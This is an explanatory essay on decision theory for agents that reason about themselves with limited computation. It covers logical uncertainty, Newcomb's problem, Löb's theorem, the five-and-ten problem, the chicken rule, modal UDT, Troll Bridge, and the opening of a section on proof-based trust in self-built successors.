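# How agents with limited computation can reason about their own future decisions

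## Why an agent that reasons about itself needs a special theory

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose among its options given what it believes and wants. Most of the theory concerns choices about such things as wagers, investments and medical treatments. A smaller literature in philosophy, mathematical logic and computer science concerns agents that must also reason about their own choices. Such an agent may need to predict what it will do tomorrow, or work out what a copy of itself is doing now, and it has limited computing time to do so. Standard decision theory does not account for this kind of self-reasoning or for the limit on computing time.

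### The standard picture

A decision problem consists of acts that the agent can perform, states of the world that it does not choose, and an outcome for each pair of an act and a state. A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent likes better. A probability function gives each state a number that measures how confident the agent is that the world is in that state. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out, an act's expected utility is usually defined as the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the corresponding states. The agent should pick an act with the highest expected utility.

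An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before a piece of evidence arrives. When the agent learns evidence E, it conditions on E, so its new probability for a state S becomes P(S | E) = P(S & E) / P(E). Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be weighted so that it lands heads nine times in ten. Before any toss, the probability of heads is 0.7, so a ticket that costs 0.73 and pays 1 if the second toss lands heads is a poor buy. If the first toss lands heads, conditioning raises the probability that the coin is weighted from 0.5 to about 0.64, and the probability of heads on the second toss to about 0.76, so the ticket is now worth buying. If the first toss lands tails, the probability of heads on the second toss falls to about 0.57, and the ticket is a worse buy than before.

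"Buy after heads, decline after tails" is a policy, a function that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. An agent could choose its policy in advance, using only its prior, or it could wait for the toss and then choose an action. The two methods agree in the coin example, but they can disagree when someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent would do in situations it may never meet. When they disagree, updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, follows the policy that is best under the prior.

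This picture assumes logical omniscience, the idealisation that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. It also assumes that the agent is outside the world it is modelling.

### A bet on a digit of pi

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, illustrate the first assumption with a choice between two payments. One equals the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi in binary notation, so it is either 0 or 1. The other is 0.6 for certain. Calculating so remote a digit is probably out of reach for any real computer, and to somebody who cannot calculate it the digit looks like a coin toss, worth 0.5. Taking the 0.6 seems plainly right. (Nobody has shown that the digit is unpredictable in the required sense. As far as the three authors know, it is an open question whether some quick method guesses such digits better than chance.)

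Standard theory cannot give this advice. The value of the digit follows from the definition of pi, and the probability axioms, as theorists usually apply them, assign probability 1 to every such truth. The expected utility of the first payment is therefore exactly 1 or 0, depending on the digit. In the 1960s, the statistician Leonard Savage complained that a person betting on a remote digit would have to compute it to obey the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether one could repair the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking took Savage's passage as his starting point and thought the problem was entirely general.

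Limited computation affects even conditioning. Bloom and Demski point out in *Logical Uncertainty* that to weigh evidence for a hypothesis, an agent must know how probable the hypothesis makes that evidence, which requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. Working out those implications can take as long as computing any digit of pi. Uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent already knows, but that it hasn't yet computed, is called logical uncertainty, or by some authors computational uncertainty. More calculation would remove it without further observation, unlike uncertainty about a coin flip.

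Simply dropping the requirement that logical truths get probability 1 goes too far, as Elga and Rayo (2021) explain in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. In their example, Dr Watson faces a hard logic puzzle with seconds left before a bomb explodes, and the answer is on a note beside him. Looking at the note is obviously sensible, but under the standard axioms Watson is already certain of the answer, so looking isn't worth even the tiny effort it takes. Without the axioms, he is allowed to look, but he is also allowed to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which is irrational by anybody's standards.

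If an agent has a single assignment of probabilities, requiring it to respect every obvious entailment also requires it to respect some unobvious ones, because a long proof can consist entirely of obvious steps. An agent that respects each step gives every line at least as much probability as the line before. It therefore gives the last line at least as much as the first, and the last line may be a theorem that took centuries to find. Elga and Rayo respond by giving one agent several probability functions, each governing its choices in different circumstances. They acknowledge that one could instead constrain how an agent's probabilities change over time. Logical induction, a procedure that keeps revising its probabilities for mathematical sentences as it computes, is closer to that alternative.

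### An agent inside its world

The second assumption is harder to notice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He presses buttons and sees pictures, and he can hold the entire game in his head. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment that she is trying to improve.

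The best-developed theory of agents like Alexei is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI assigns a prior probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, with more weight on shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in all of those environments. But no computer program could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI itself.

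Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She also cannot be logically omniscient. Her own choice is a fact about the environment that she might in principle deduce. Because she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, she can alter herself or build something new to carry on her work. An agent's successor is a later version of it, or a new agent that it builds or modifies.

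For an agent in Emmy's position, logical omniscience can be contradictory as well as unrealistic. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer with two options. Option a₀ pays 0.5 for certain. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program, when run on this very problem, chooses a₀, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and always takes the better option cannot consistently choose either one. If it is going to choose a₀, it knows that a₁ pays 1, so it chooses a₁. If it is going to choose a₁, it knows that a₁ pays 0, so it chooses a₀. No agent can therefore satisfy the standard theory in this problem.

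### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers had met a milder form of the difficulty decades earlier, in cases where an agent's choice is evidence about something that it cannot influence. They disagree about how the probability of a state should depend on the act. Write u for utility and let the sums run over the possible states S:

Evidential decision theory: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A & S)

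Causal decision theory: EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) · u(A & S)

The evidential formula uses the ordinary conditional probability of S given A. In the causal formula, "A > S" means "if the agent did A, then S would obtain". Robert Stalnaker suggested this version in a 1972 letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it as one of several formulations that agree in ordinary cases.

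Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969, separates the two theories. An agent sees a transparent box that holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque box that holds either a million or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that the agent would leave the other box behind. The payoffs in dollars are:

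| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility equals money. By the evidential formula, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. The evidential agent therefore takes one box, and would do so for any accuracy above 50.05 per cent. The causal agent reasons that its choice can't change a forecast that has already been made. Let p be the probability that the forecast was "one box". Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so the causal agent takes both boxes because doing so is worth 1,000 dollars more for any value of p.

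The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that an agent who took one box would still have done better by taking both. Some concede that before the forecast, a rational agent would cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though acting on it later is irrational. This position is awkward for an agent that can rewrite its own program, since the agent would have reason to replace itself with one that is irrational under causal decision theory.

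Evidential reasoning also has problems. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine a share-trading agent that gives a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. A researcher who predicts the agent perfectly, and who knows whether there is a scandal, sends it a demand for 100 million dollars in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains this rule. An evidential agent that receives it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses 100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses 150 million. So it pays, though paying has no effect on whether a scandal took place. An agent disposed to pay receives the demand 99.6 per cent of the time and loses about 100.2 million on average, while an agent disposed to refuse loses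 an average of 0.6 million. Soares and Fallenstein designed the case to avoid an earlier defence by Eells, who had argued that in most cases enough self-knowledge keeps an evidential agent from paying for good news in this way.

Both formulas also fail in a more basic way for an agent that knows what it will do. If the agent is certain not to do A, then P(A) = 0, and P(S | A) is undefined because it becomes 0/0. The causal formula fails because of how it handles the conditional "if the agent did A, then S would obtain." On Stalnaker's account, this conditional is true if S holds in the nearest possible world where the agent does A, and automatically true if there is no such world. If we hold the agent's program and input fixed, no possible world contains an output that the program does not return. Every conditional about an act the agent does not take is then true, including pairs that contradict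 each other. We can avoid this by treating the act as a single event that can be separated from its causes and set at will. But Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of the world contains transistors or neurons and no such basic event.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

If an agent is a deterministic program, its output is a mathematical fact, so the agent can also study itself by looking for proofs about that output. Theorems of Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb limit what such proofs can establish.

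A formal theory consists of axioms and everything that follows from them by logic. Peano arithmetic, the standard example, has axioms for addition and multiplication of the whole numbers and the principle of mathematical induction. Although it is about numbers, it can express facts about proofs. Sentences and proofs are strings of symbols, and one can code any string as a number. A computer can check whether the number n codes a proof of the sentence with code m, and Peano arithmetic has a formula for every relation that a computer can check. "P is provable" is then the arithmetical sentence "there is a number that codes a proof of P", which logicians abbreviate as □P.

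For a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, this formula satisfies three conditions, where A and B are any sentences:

1. If T proves A, then T proves □A.
2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. T proves □A → □□A.

Condition 1 holds because T can verify any particular proof by calculation. Condition 2 holds because a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A yields a proof of B. Condition 3 is condition 1 formalized inside T. According to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, proving it takes about a dozen tedious pages.

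The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931), no consistent theory of this kind proves its own ¬□⊥.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general. Anyone who relies on Peano arithmetic presumably accepts that if it proves a sentence P, then P is true. Löb showed that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. So Peano arithmetic cannot prove "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable, then it is true" unless it can prove the conjecture.

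Löb's proof resembles a well-known paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that S is true. Then both S and its "if" clause hold, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. This is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof starts from the assumption that T proves □P → P and replaces "true" with "provable", which turns the paradox into a valid argument.

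1. By a lemma of Gödel's, which lets one build sentences that refer to themselves, there is a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ (□S → P).
2. In particular T proves S → (□S → P). Condition 1 puts a box in front of this whole sentence, and two uses of condition 2 move the box inwards. So T proves □S → (□□S → □P).
3. By condition 3, T proves □S → □□S. Together with step 2 this gives □S → □P.
4. By supposition T proves □P → P. Hence T proves □S → P.
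5. But □S → P is the right-hand side of step 1. Hence T proves S.
6. By condition 1, T proves □S. Together with step 4 this gives P.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that the theory is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this sentence also proves ⊥, a contradiction.

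### Four tasks

Emmy faces four problems that Alexei does not. One is that she has to judge actions she will not take, and the formulas above break down for those actions. Searching for proofs about what each action would lead to does not solve this. In the five-and-ten problem, Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem to show that an agent choosing between five dollars and ten can prove that taking the ten would get it nothing, and so take the five.

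An agent that reasons about itself has to predict its own choices in situations where the prediction may change the choice. This happens with the offer that pays 1 to an agent that turns it down.

The agent has to hold reasonable beliefs about computations she has not finished. Assigning a probability of one half to a distant digit of pi is easy, but mathematical claims are related in ways she discovers only gradually, and her probabilities should reflect the connections she has found so far.

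Finally, she has to decide whether to trust her successors. Suppose that she reasons in Peano arithmetic and is considering a successor that will act on whatever it proves from the same axioms. To establish in advance that whatever the successor proves is true, she would have to prove □P → P for every sentence P on which it might act. By Löb's theorem, she can do this only for sentences that she can already prove. Researchers call the search for agents that can still approve of successors like themselves tiling.

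## Judging actions one will not take

To choose the better of two actions, an agent has to work out what each would lead to, including the one it will reject. If the agent is a deterministic program that knows its own text, taking the rejected action is mathematically impossible, just as it is impossible for 7 to be even. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a computation returned an output that it does not return. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of which of these claims are right.

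The standard test case is the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, but not both. Any acceptable decision procedure should lead the agent to take the ten.

### Conditioning on an action of probability zero

Suppose the agent compares the bills using the evidential formula and has already worked out that it will take the five. The conditional probabilities for the ten are then all 0/0, so the value of the ten is undefined, and the agent cannot detect its mistake from the formula.

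No agent can be certain that its hardware will run its program correctly, so the probability of taking the ten is never quite zero, but the expected value of taking it may still be misleading. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse action and would take the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose the agent takes the ten only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, and that a damaged agent goes on to lose 20 dollars through other mistakes. Given that it takes the ten, its expected payoff is 10 − 20 = −10, so the five looks better. This figure is accurate for this agent, but only because the agent always takes the five when it is undamaged, and it does that because of the figure.

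Demski and Garrabrant discuss a similar agent that always turns left because it believes it would have to be insane to turn right. They conclude that uncertainty can make the expectations well defined without making them reasonable. A stronger remedy is exploration, in which the agent sometimes takes the neglected action to learn what happens. Exploration has its own problems, which a later section covers.

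### How a valid proof leads the agent to take five dollars

An agent could avoid probabilities and look for proofs of what each action would bring. Demski and Garrabrant give this example, in which A is the agent and U is the world, which returns the agent's payoff:

```
A():
    search for proofs, up to some length limit, of sentences
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
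    if the search finds one with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5: return 5
```

Each program can use quining, a standard programming trick, to refer to the full text of both programs. The agent takes the five only if it finds a proof that the five is better, and takes the ten otherwise. The world pays out whatever the agent picks, so one would expect no such proof to exist.

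Let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)". The following argument, which Peano arithmetic can carry out, shows that P is provable, although its second half looks false. As before, □P means that P is provable, and we assume for now that the search has no length limit.

1. Suppose □P.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof of P. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so x > y and the agent returns 5. Hence A() = 5.
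3. By the text of U, it follows that U() = 5. So the first half of P is true.
4. Since A() = 5, the statement A() = 10 is false. A conditional with a false "if" clause is true whatever its "then" clause says, so A() = 10 → U() = 0 is true. This is the second half of P.
5. So P is true. Steps 1 to 5 together prove □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five dollars. P is true, and every step of the proof is valid, but the second half of P is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten. A proof is called spurious if it shows that an action has bad consequences, and this conclusion is true only because the agent doesn't take that action.

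If the limit on proof length is very low, the agent misses this proof and takes the ten by default. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for proofs of bounded length, and once the limit is high enough, the agent always takes the five. Extra computing time therefore causes the mistake, and the agent cannot discover it by thinking for longer. The agent can also prove the sensible conditional A() = 10 → U() = 10, but this does not contradict A() = 10 → U() = 0. Together they imply only that the agent does not take the ten, which is true.

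### The chicken rule

One repair prevents the agent from ever proving that it will reject an action. The agent follows three steps:

1. If the theory proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, look for a payoff u such that the theory proves A() = a → U() = u.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found.

Researchers call the first step the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", because the agent threatens to do the opposite of anything it proves about what it will do.

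To see how the rule blocks the spurious proof, suppose the theory proved A() = 10 → U() = 0. It also proves A() = 10 → U() = 10, which follows from the text of U alone. It would then prove A() ≠ 10, because taking the ten would give two different payoffs. But the first step would then make the agent take the ten, so the theory would have proved something false, which cannot happen if it proves only truths. The agent can therefore find only the payoffs 5 for the five and 10 for the ten, and it takes the ten. The same reasoning leads the agent to take one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs the agent's program to forecast its choice.

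An agent of this general kind needs the playing-chicken rule, even though it looks like a hack. Suppose an agent's program guarantees that if it proves "I will not take action a", it does something other than a. The theory can prove this from the program's source code, so it proves □(A() ≠ a) → A() ≠ a. By Löb's theorem, it then proves A() ≠ a. This proof doesn't depend on the payoff of a, so the agent avoids a even when that payoff is enormous. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked out a precise version of this result for agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, provided that the order is simple. According to the abstract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New report* (2014), playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour for this class of agents.

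The chicken rule has a drawback, because it protects the agent by making the agent's own choice impossible to prove in advance. It is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its program would keep such a rule. The rule also gives a strange meaning to "what if I took the other action". The agent evaluates that action by assuming that it takes it and deriving what follows in its theory. If the agent will in fact reject the action, it could take it only in circumstances where it has proved that it would not, which triggers the chicken rule.

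### Changing the order of the search

The example agent treats the two actions differently, since it takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten if it doesn't. A more even-handed agent would accept the first proof it finds about the outcomes of both actions, then take the action with the better proven outcome. Its choice would then depend on the order in which it searches for proofs.

The order matters because an agent cannot protect itself just by checking that its proofs are valid. Benja Fallenstein first pointed out the danger of spurious proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) then described an agent that receives its proofs from a separate program. Action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields 10. The agent checks each proof and acts on it if it is valid. The program looks for a proof of the sentence "action 1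 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". If it finds one, the agent takes action 1, which makes the sentence true. By Löb's theorem the sentence is provable, so the program finds a proof and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

Searching for the shortest proofs first works in the original five-and-ten problem, because the sensible proof is very short. It can lead the agent to the worse action when the world is harder to analyse. Slepnev's post describes a world that performs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. The sensible proof has to follow the whole calculation, which makes it long. A spurious proof can skip the calculation by showing that the agent never takes the 10, so the calculation never runs. If the calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the same agent would still take the 5, which would then be the right action, but it would do so for the wrong reason.

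Searching by outcome, from best to worst, is more successful. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, set out this procedure, which they call proof-based UDT. Here E is the environment, which returns an outcome:

```
UDT(E, A):
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if Peano arithmetic proves "A() = a → E() = o":
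                return a
    return the first action
```

In the five-and-ten problem, the best outcome is 10. If the agent considers the five first, it looks for a proof of A() = 5 → E() = 10. If there were one, the agent would take the five and receive 5, which would make the proved statement false. Assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, there is no such proof. The agent then looks for a proof of A() = 10 → E() = 10, finds one, and takes the ten without checking which action leads to 0.

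This procedure has no explicit chicken rule, but its search order gives the same protection. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that the agent will not take some action a. It would then also prove that a leads to the best outcome, because anything follows from a false assumption. The agent would therefore stop during its first pass through the actions. Returning a would contradict the original proof, so the agent must return some other action that provably leads to the best outcome. So if the agent does not get the best outcome, it cannot rule out any of its actions, and every implication it finds is genuine.

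Soares and Fallenstein also run the procedure on a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. The agent finds no proof that either action leads to 3, because its opponent always takes the same action. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates. Nobody had to tell the agent where in the environment its copy was, since any proof about the outcome takes the copy into account.

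However, the procedure works only when an agent applies it to itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider using it to find the best action for a program that always returns "Low", in an environment where High leads to 3, Med to 2 and Low to 1. Peano arithmetic easily proves that the program does not return "Med", so it also proves, vacuously, that if the program returned "Med", the outcome would be 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it selects Med as the best action. A correct theory of logical counterfactuals would presumably select High, whichever agent applied it.

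The procedure also needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, which no computer program can do in general. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best action, not to propose a practical algorithm. They are more concerned that the procedure cannot handle chance, and that it fails where Peano arithmetic is too weak to settle what an action leads to. The second problem may well arise when other agents are searching for proofs about the agent using the procedure.

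### Modal UDT and its optimality result

Slepnev restated the procedure in provability logic, which studies what theories can prove about their own proofs. This version is known as modal UDT because □, the logic's symbol for provability, is a modal operator. The "updateless" in UDT is slightly misleading, since the procedure has little to do with ignoring evidence, and Demski now prefers to call it proof-based decision theory. The restatement lets us state exactly which problems the procedure solves.

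In this setting, a decision problem is a list of formulas P₁, …, Pₙ, one for each outcome. Each formula states the conditions under which that outcome occurs, using sentences such as "the agent takes action 1", ordinary logical connectives and □. Write a and b for the lists of sentences that describe what two agents do. The problem is provably extensional if provability logic proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

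A problem is fair, in one precise sense, if the logic can prove that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Each action i then leads to a fixed outcome f(i), regardless of how the agent reasoned.

For every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best possible outcome if it searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic plus φ. The proof simply lets φ state what the function f is:

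1. With φ as an axiom, the theory proves for every action i that if the agent takes i, the outcome is f(i). So by the time the search reaches the best achievable outcome, it finds an action that leads there.
2. The search cannot stop earlier at a better outcome. If it did, the agent would take the action it had found. The theory proves only truths, so the agent would get an outcome better than any action leads to, which is impossible.

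*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* removes much of the worry that putting the answer into the axioms is cheating. It shows that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision procedure expressible in the same logic, provided its axioms are strong enough to prove what the rival does and what outcome the rival gets. A comment on the post adds that a strong enough axiom asserting consistency can replace the special axioms for each problem. The result also holds for the version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

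No single version of modal UDT is optimal for every problem, because how strong the axiom must be depends on the problem. For any given version, there is a problem that gives 1 to any agent whose action differs from the one that version takes in the same problem, and 0 to any agent whose action matches. That version always gets 0, while a one-line program that takes the other action gets 1. The problem is provably extensional, and a version with stronger axioms can prove which action the weaker version takes and take the other one.

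The result does not cover problems in which the payoff depends on what someone can prove about the agent. Suppose the ten-dollar bill becomes worthless if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent will not take it. A program that always takes the ten gets 10 dollars, assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Modal UDT that searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic takes the five, because it can prove that if it takes the ten, Peano arithmetic also proves that it won't, which makes the bill worthless.

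### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, illustrates this weakness with a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but can also take a worse route through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a "dumb reason", such as unsound logic. In the first version, the troll blows it up exactly when the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

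| | Peano arithmetic is consistent | Peano arithmetic is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses the bridge | +10 | −10 |
| Agent takes the stream | 0 | 0 |

Almost all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the payoff for crossing would be 10. Suppose the agent uses the procedure that searches from the best outcome down and considers crossing first at each outcome. Let C be the sentence "the agent crosses" and B the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". One can argue as follows inside Peano arithmetic.

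1. Suppose □B, and suppose C.
2. The agent can prove that the stream pays 0, so its search stops at outcome 0 or earlier. Since it crosses, it must have found a proof that crossing pays 10 or a proof that crossing pays 0.
3. Either proof, combined with □B, gives crossing two different payoffs. So it is provable that the agent does not cross: □¬C.
4. From ¬C it follows vacuously that if the agent crosses, the payoff is 10. This is the first sentence the agent looks for, so the agent crosses, and Peano arithmetic can verify that it does: □C.
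5. □C and □¬C together mean that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. Steps 1 to 5 show that if □B, then crossing leads to −10. This is □B → B.
7. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent has proved that crossing would get it blown up, so it takes the stream.

One can defend the agent's choice not to cross. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the agent cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so it cannot prove that the bridge is safe. An agent that acts only on proofs should therefore stay off it. A commenter on the post argued that the agent's reasoning is also sane, because the agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. That would mean it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do, so the bridge would blow up.

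Demski accepts the agent's choice but not its reasoning. He thinks the agent should be uncertain about what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would explode. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. In reply to the commenter, he compares the case to chess. A player who wants to know whether a move is good has to work out what it leads to. If she instead assumes that only a mad player would make the move, and that a mad player would play the rest of the game badly, she may reject a good move only because she never makes it.

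The agent's choice is harder to defend in a version with probabilities. The agent crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, and takes the stream if it assigns probability 0 to taking the stream. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value, choosing the stream if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing has utility −10, and it crosses anyway. It is certain of whatever it can prove, so a higher expected value cannot be the reason it crossed. It must have crossed because of the first rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. A proof that crossing is bad would again make crossing bad, and Löb's theorem implies that the agent can therefore prove that crossing is bad.

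The agent refuses to cross however small the loss is, because it is certain that crossing leads to the bad outcome and so never weighs the risk. If the loss from the explosion were only 0.000001, an agent that was 99 per cent confident in its own logic should value crossing at about 9.9. The agent's conditional belief could be defended as correct, since it could cross only through the first rule, but this defence treats the agent's own action as evidence about its condition. Evidential decision theory does the same, and the cosmic ray example showed that this can lead to bad decisions.

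Demski maintains that the argument does not require logical omniscience, and that an agent only needs to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. That claim is less secure than the derivation, because Löb's theorem applies to theories that meet the three conditions in the previous section, and a reasoner that can prove only finitely many things does not meet them as they stand.

Strengthening the agent's axioms solves only some versions of the problem. In the first version, the troll responds only to the agent's action and to whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the problem is provably extensional and the optimality result applies. An agent that adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic to its axioms can prove that crossing yields 10, and it crosses. But if the troll tests the consistency of the enlarged theory instead, this agent doesn't cross either, by the original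 argument.

Demski describes the result as a catch-22. Agents need the chicken rule, or something that does the same job, to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule also makes them vulnerable at the bridge. Abandoning it would bring back the mistakes of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common than trolls. Demski leaves open the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard, and that any agent that reasons logically will be vulnerable to it.

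### What would make a logical counterfactual right

Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Stalnaker's account makes all counterpossibles true, so it doesn't help in comparing actions. Yet some counterpossibles seem more reasonable than others. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the conjecture that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists think it is false. Still, it seems right that if it were true, the cryptography that protects the internet would fail, and a proof that P ≠ NP would not obviously make this claim less reasonable. But formal logic gives no reason to prefer the claim to its opposite.

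One attempt to do better borrows from causal decision theory, which can represent the world as a graph and evaluate an action by changing the value of one node. A logical version would include a node for the agent's algorithm, and changing that node would also change every copy of the algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein find two gaps in this idea. First, nobody knows how to draw the graph, which requires recognising the same algorithm even when it is disguised or written in another programming language. Second, nobody has defined how a change to one mathematical fact should spread to others. The change should clearly affect an opponent that does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time, but it is much less clear what should happen to an opponent that relies on an imperfect model of the agent.

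Researchers also disagree about how widely the problem applies. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm. Its proponents admit that they lack a full account of counterpossibles. Kocurek argues that the problem arises only under a fairly strong assumption, which rarely holds for human agents but may hold for artificial ones. A person who does not know her own program can imagine choosing differently without contradicting anything she knows.

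Perhaps there are no correct logical counterfactuals. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the right answer to the five-and-ten problem seems obvious to us because we stand outside it. We have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, so we can imagine swapping in a different agent, but an agent inside the problem has to make that division for itself. They add that absurd counterfactuals are sometimes harmless. Someone who takes the ten may think, "I'd have to be blind to take the five", and she still ends up with ten dollars. An absurd counterfactual leads to a bad choice only when it is about the better action. Even if agents invent their counterfactuals, Demski and Garrabrant think we still have to explain how people manage to take the ten.

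Nate Soares starts from the inconsistency of the rejected option and holds that the purpose of a decision is to make bad outcomes inconsistent. A deterministic agent always makes all but one of its options impossible, and a good agent makes the worse ones impossible. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives an example. A researcher who predicts the agent perfectly has a computer virus that, once released, will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if the agent would pay. Once the virus is out, paying looks cheaper than refusing. But if the agent would refuse, the researcher never releases the virus, so it is impossible for the agent to face the demand.

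Soares's view explains why an agent shouldn't be troubled to find that an option contradicts its own program, but not how the agent should choose which option that will be. The agent that takes the five dollars has also made an option inconsistent with its program, namely taking the ten.

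## Trusting a successor by proof

If an agent can write programs, building a successor is one of the actions it has to judge, and the consequences of building one depend on everything the successor later does. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs could approve a successor that works the same way.

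Demski's project description *Seeking Collaborators* defines success as tiling. A set of properties tiles if agents that have them, and whose successors have them, will never change those properties when they modify themselves. Even an agent that never rewrites its program has to consider whether it can trust a successor, because leaving a decision until tomorrow means relying on tomorrow's agent to make it.

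### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent reasons in a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, and has a goal that a sentence G expresses. For each action b, let b also stand for the sentence "the agent performs b". The agent follows one rule:

Perform b only if T proves b → G.

It does not look for the best action. Any action that provably meets the goal will do.

Suppose the agent is a program that controls the gates of a dam, and G is the sentence "the reservoir never overflows". Each hour the program can open a gate, close a gate, do nothing or replace itself with a new program. Assume for simplicity that doing nothing is always safe. The new program would follow the same rule and use the same theory, but it would run on a faster computer and could find proofs in an hour that would take the old program a year.

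If the old program could work out what the new one would do in every situation and check each action, it would have little reason to install the new one. So an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions, a requirement that *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) calls the Vingean principle. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked that an author cannot work out what a character much cleverer than the author would do.

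Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates the principle with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves; if they could, they would have been able to play as well as it did. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe its moves would tend to win. In the formal model, the agent may mention its successor's actions only in general statements such as "for every action b, if the successor performs b, then …".

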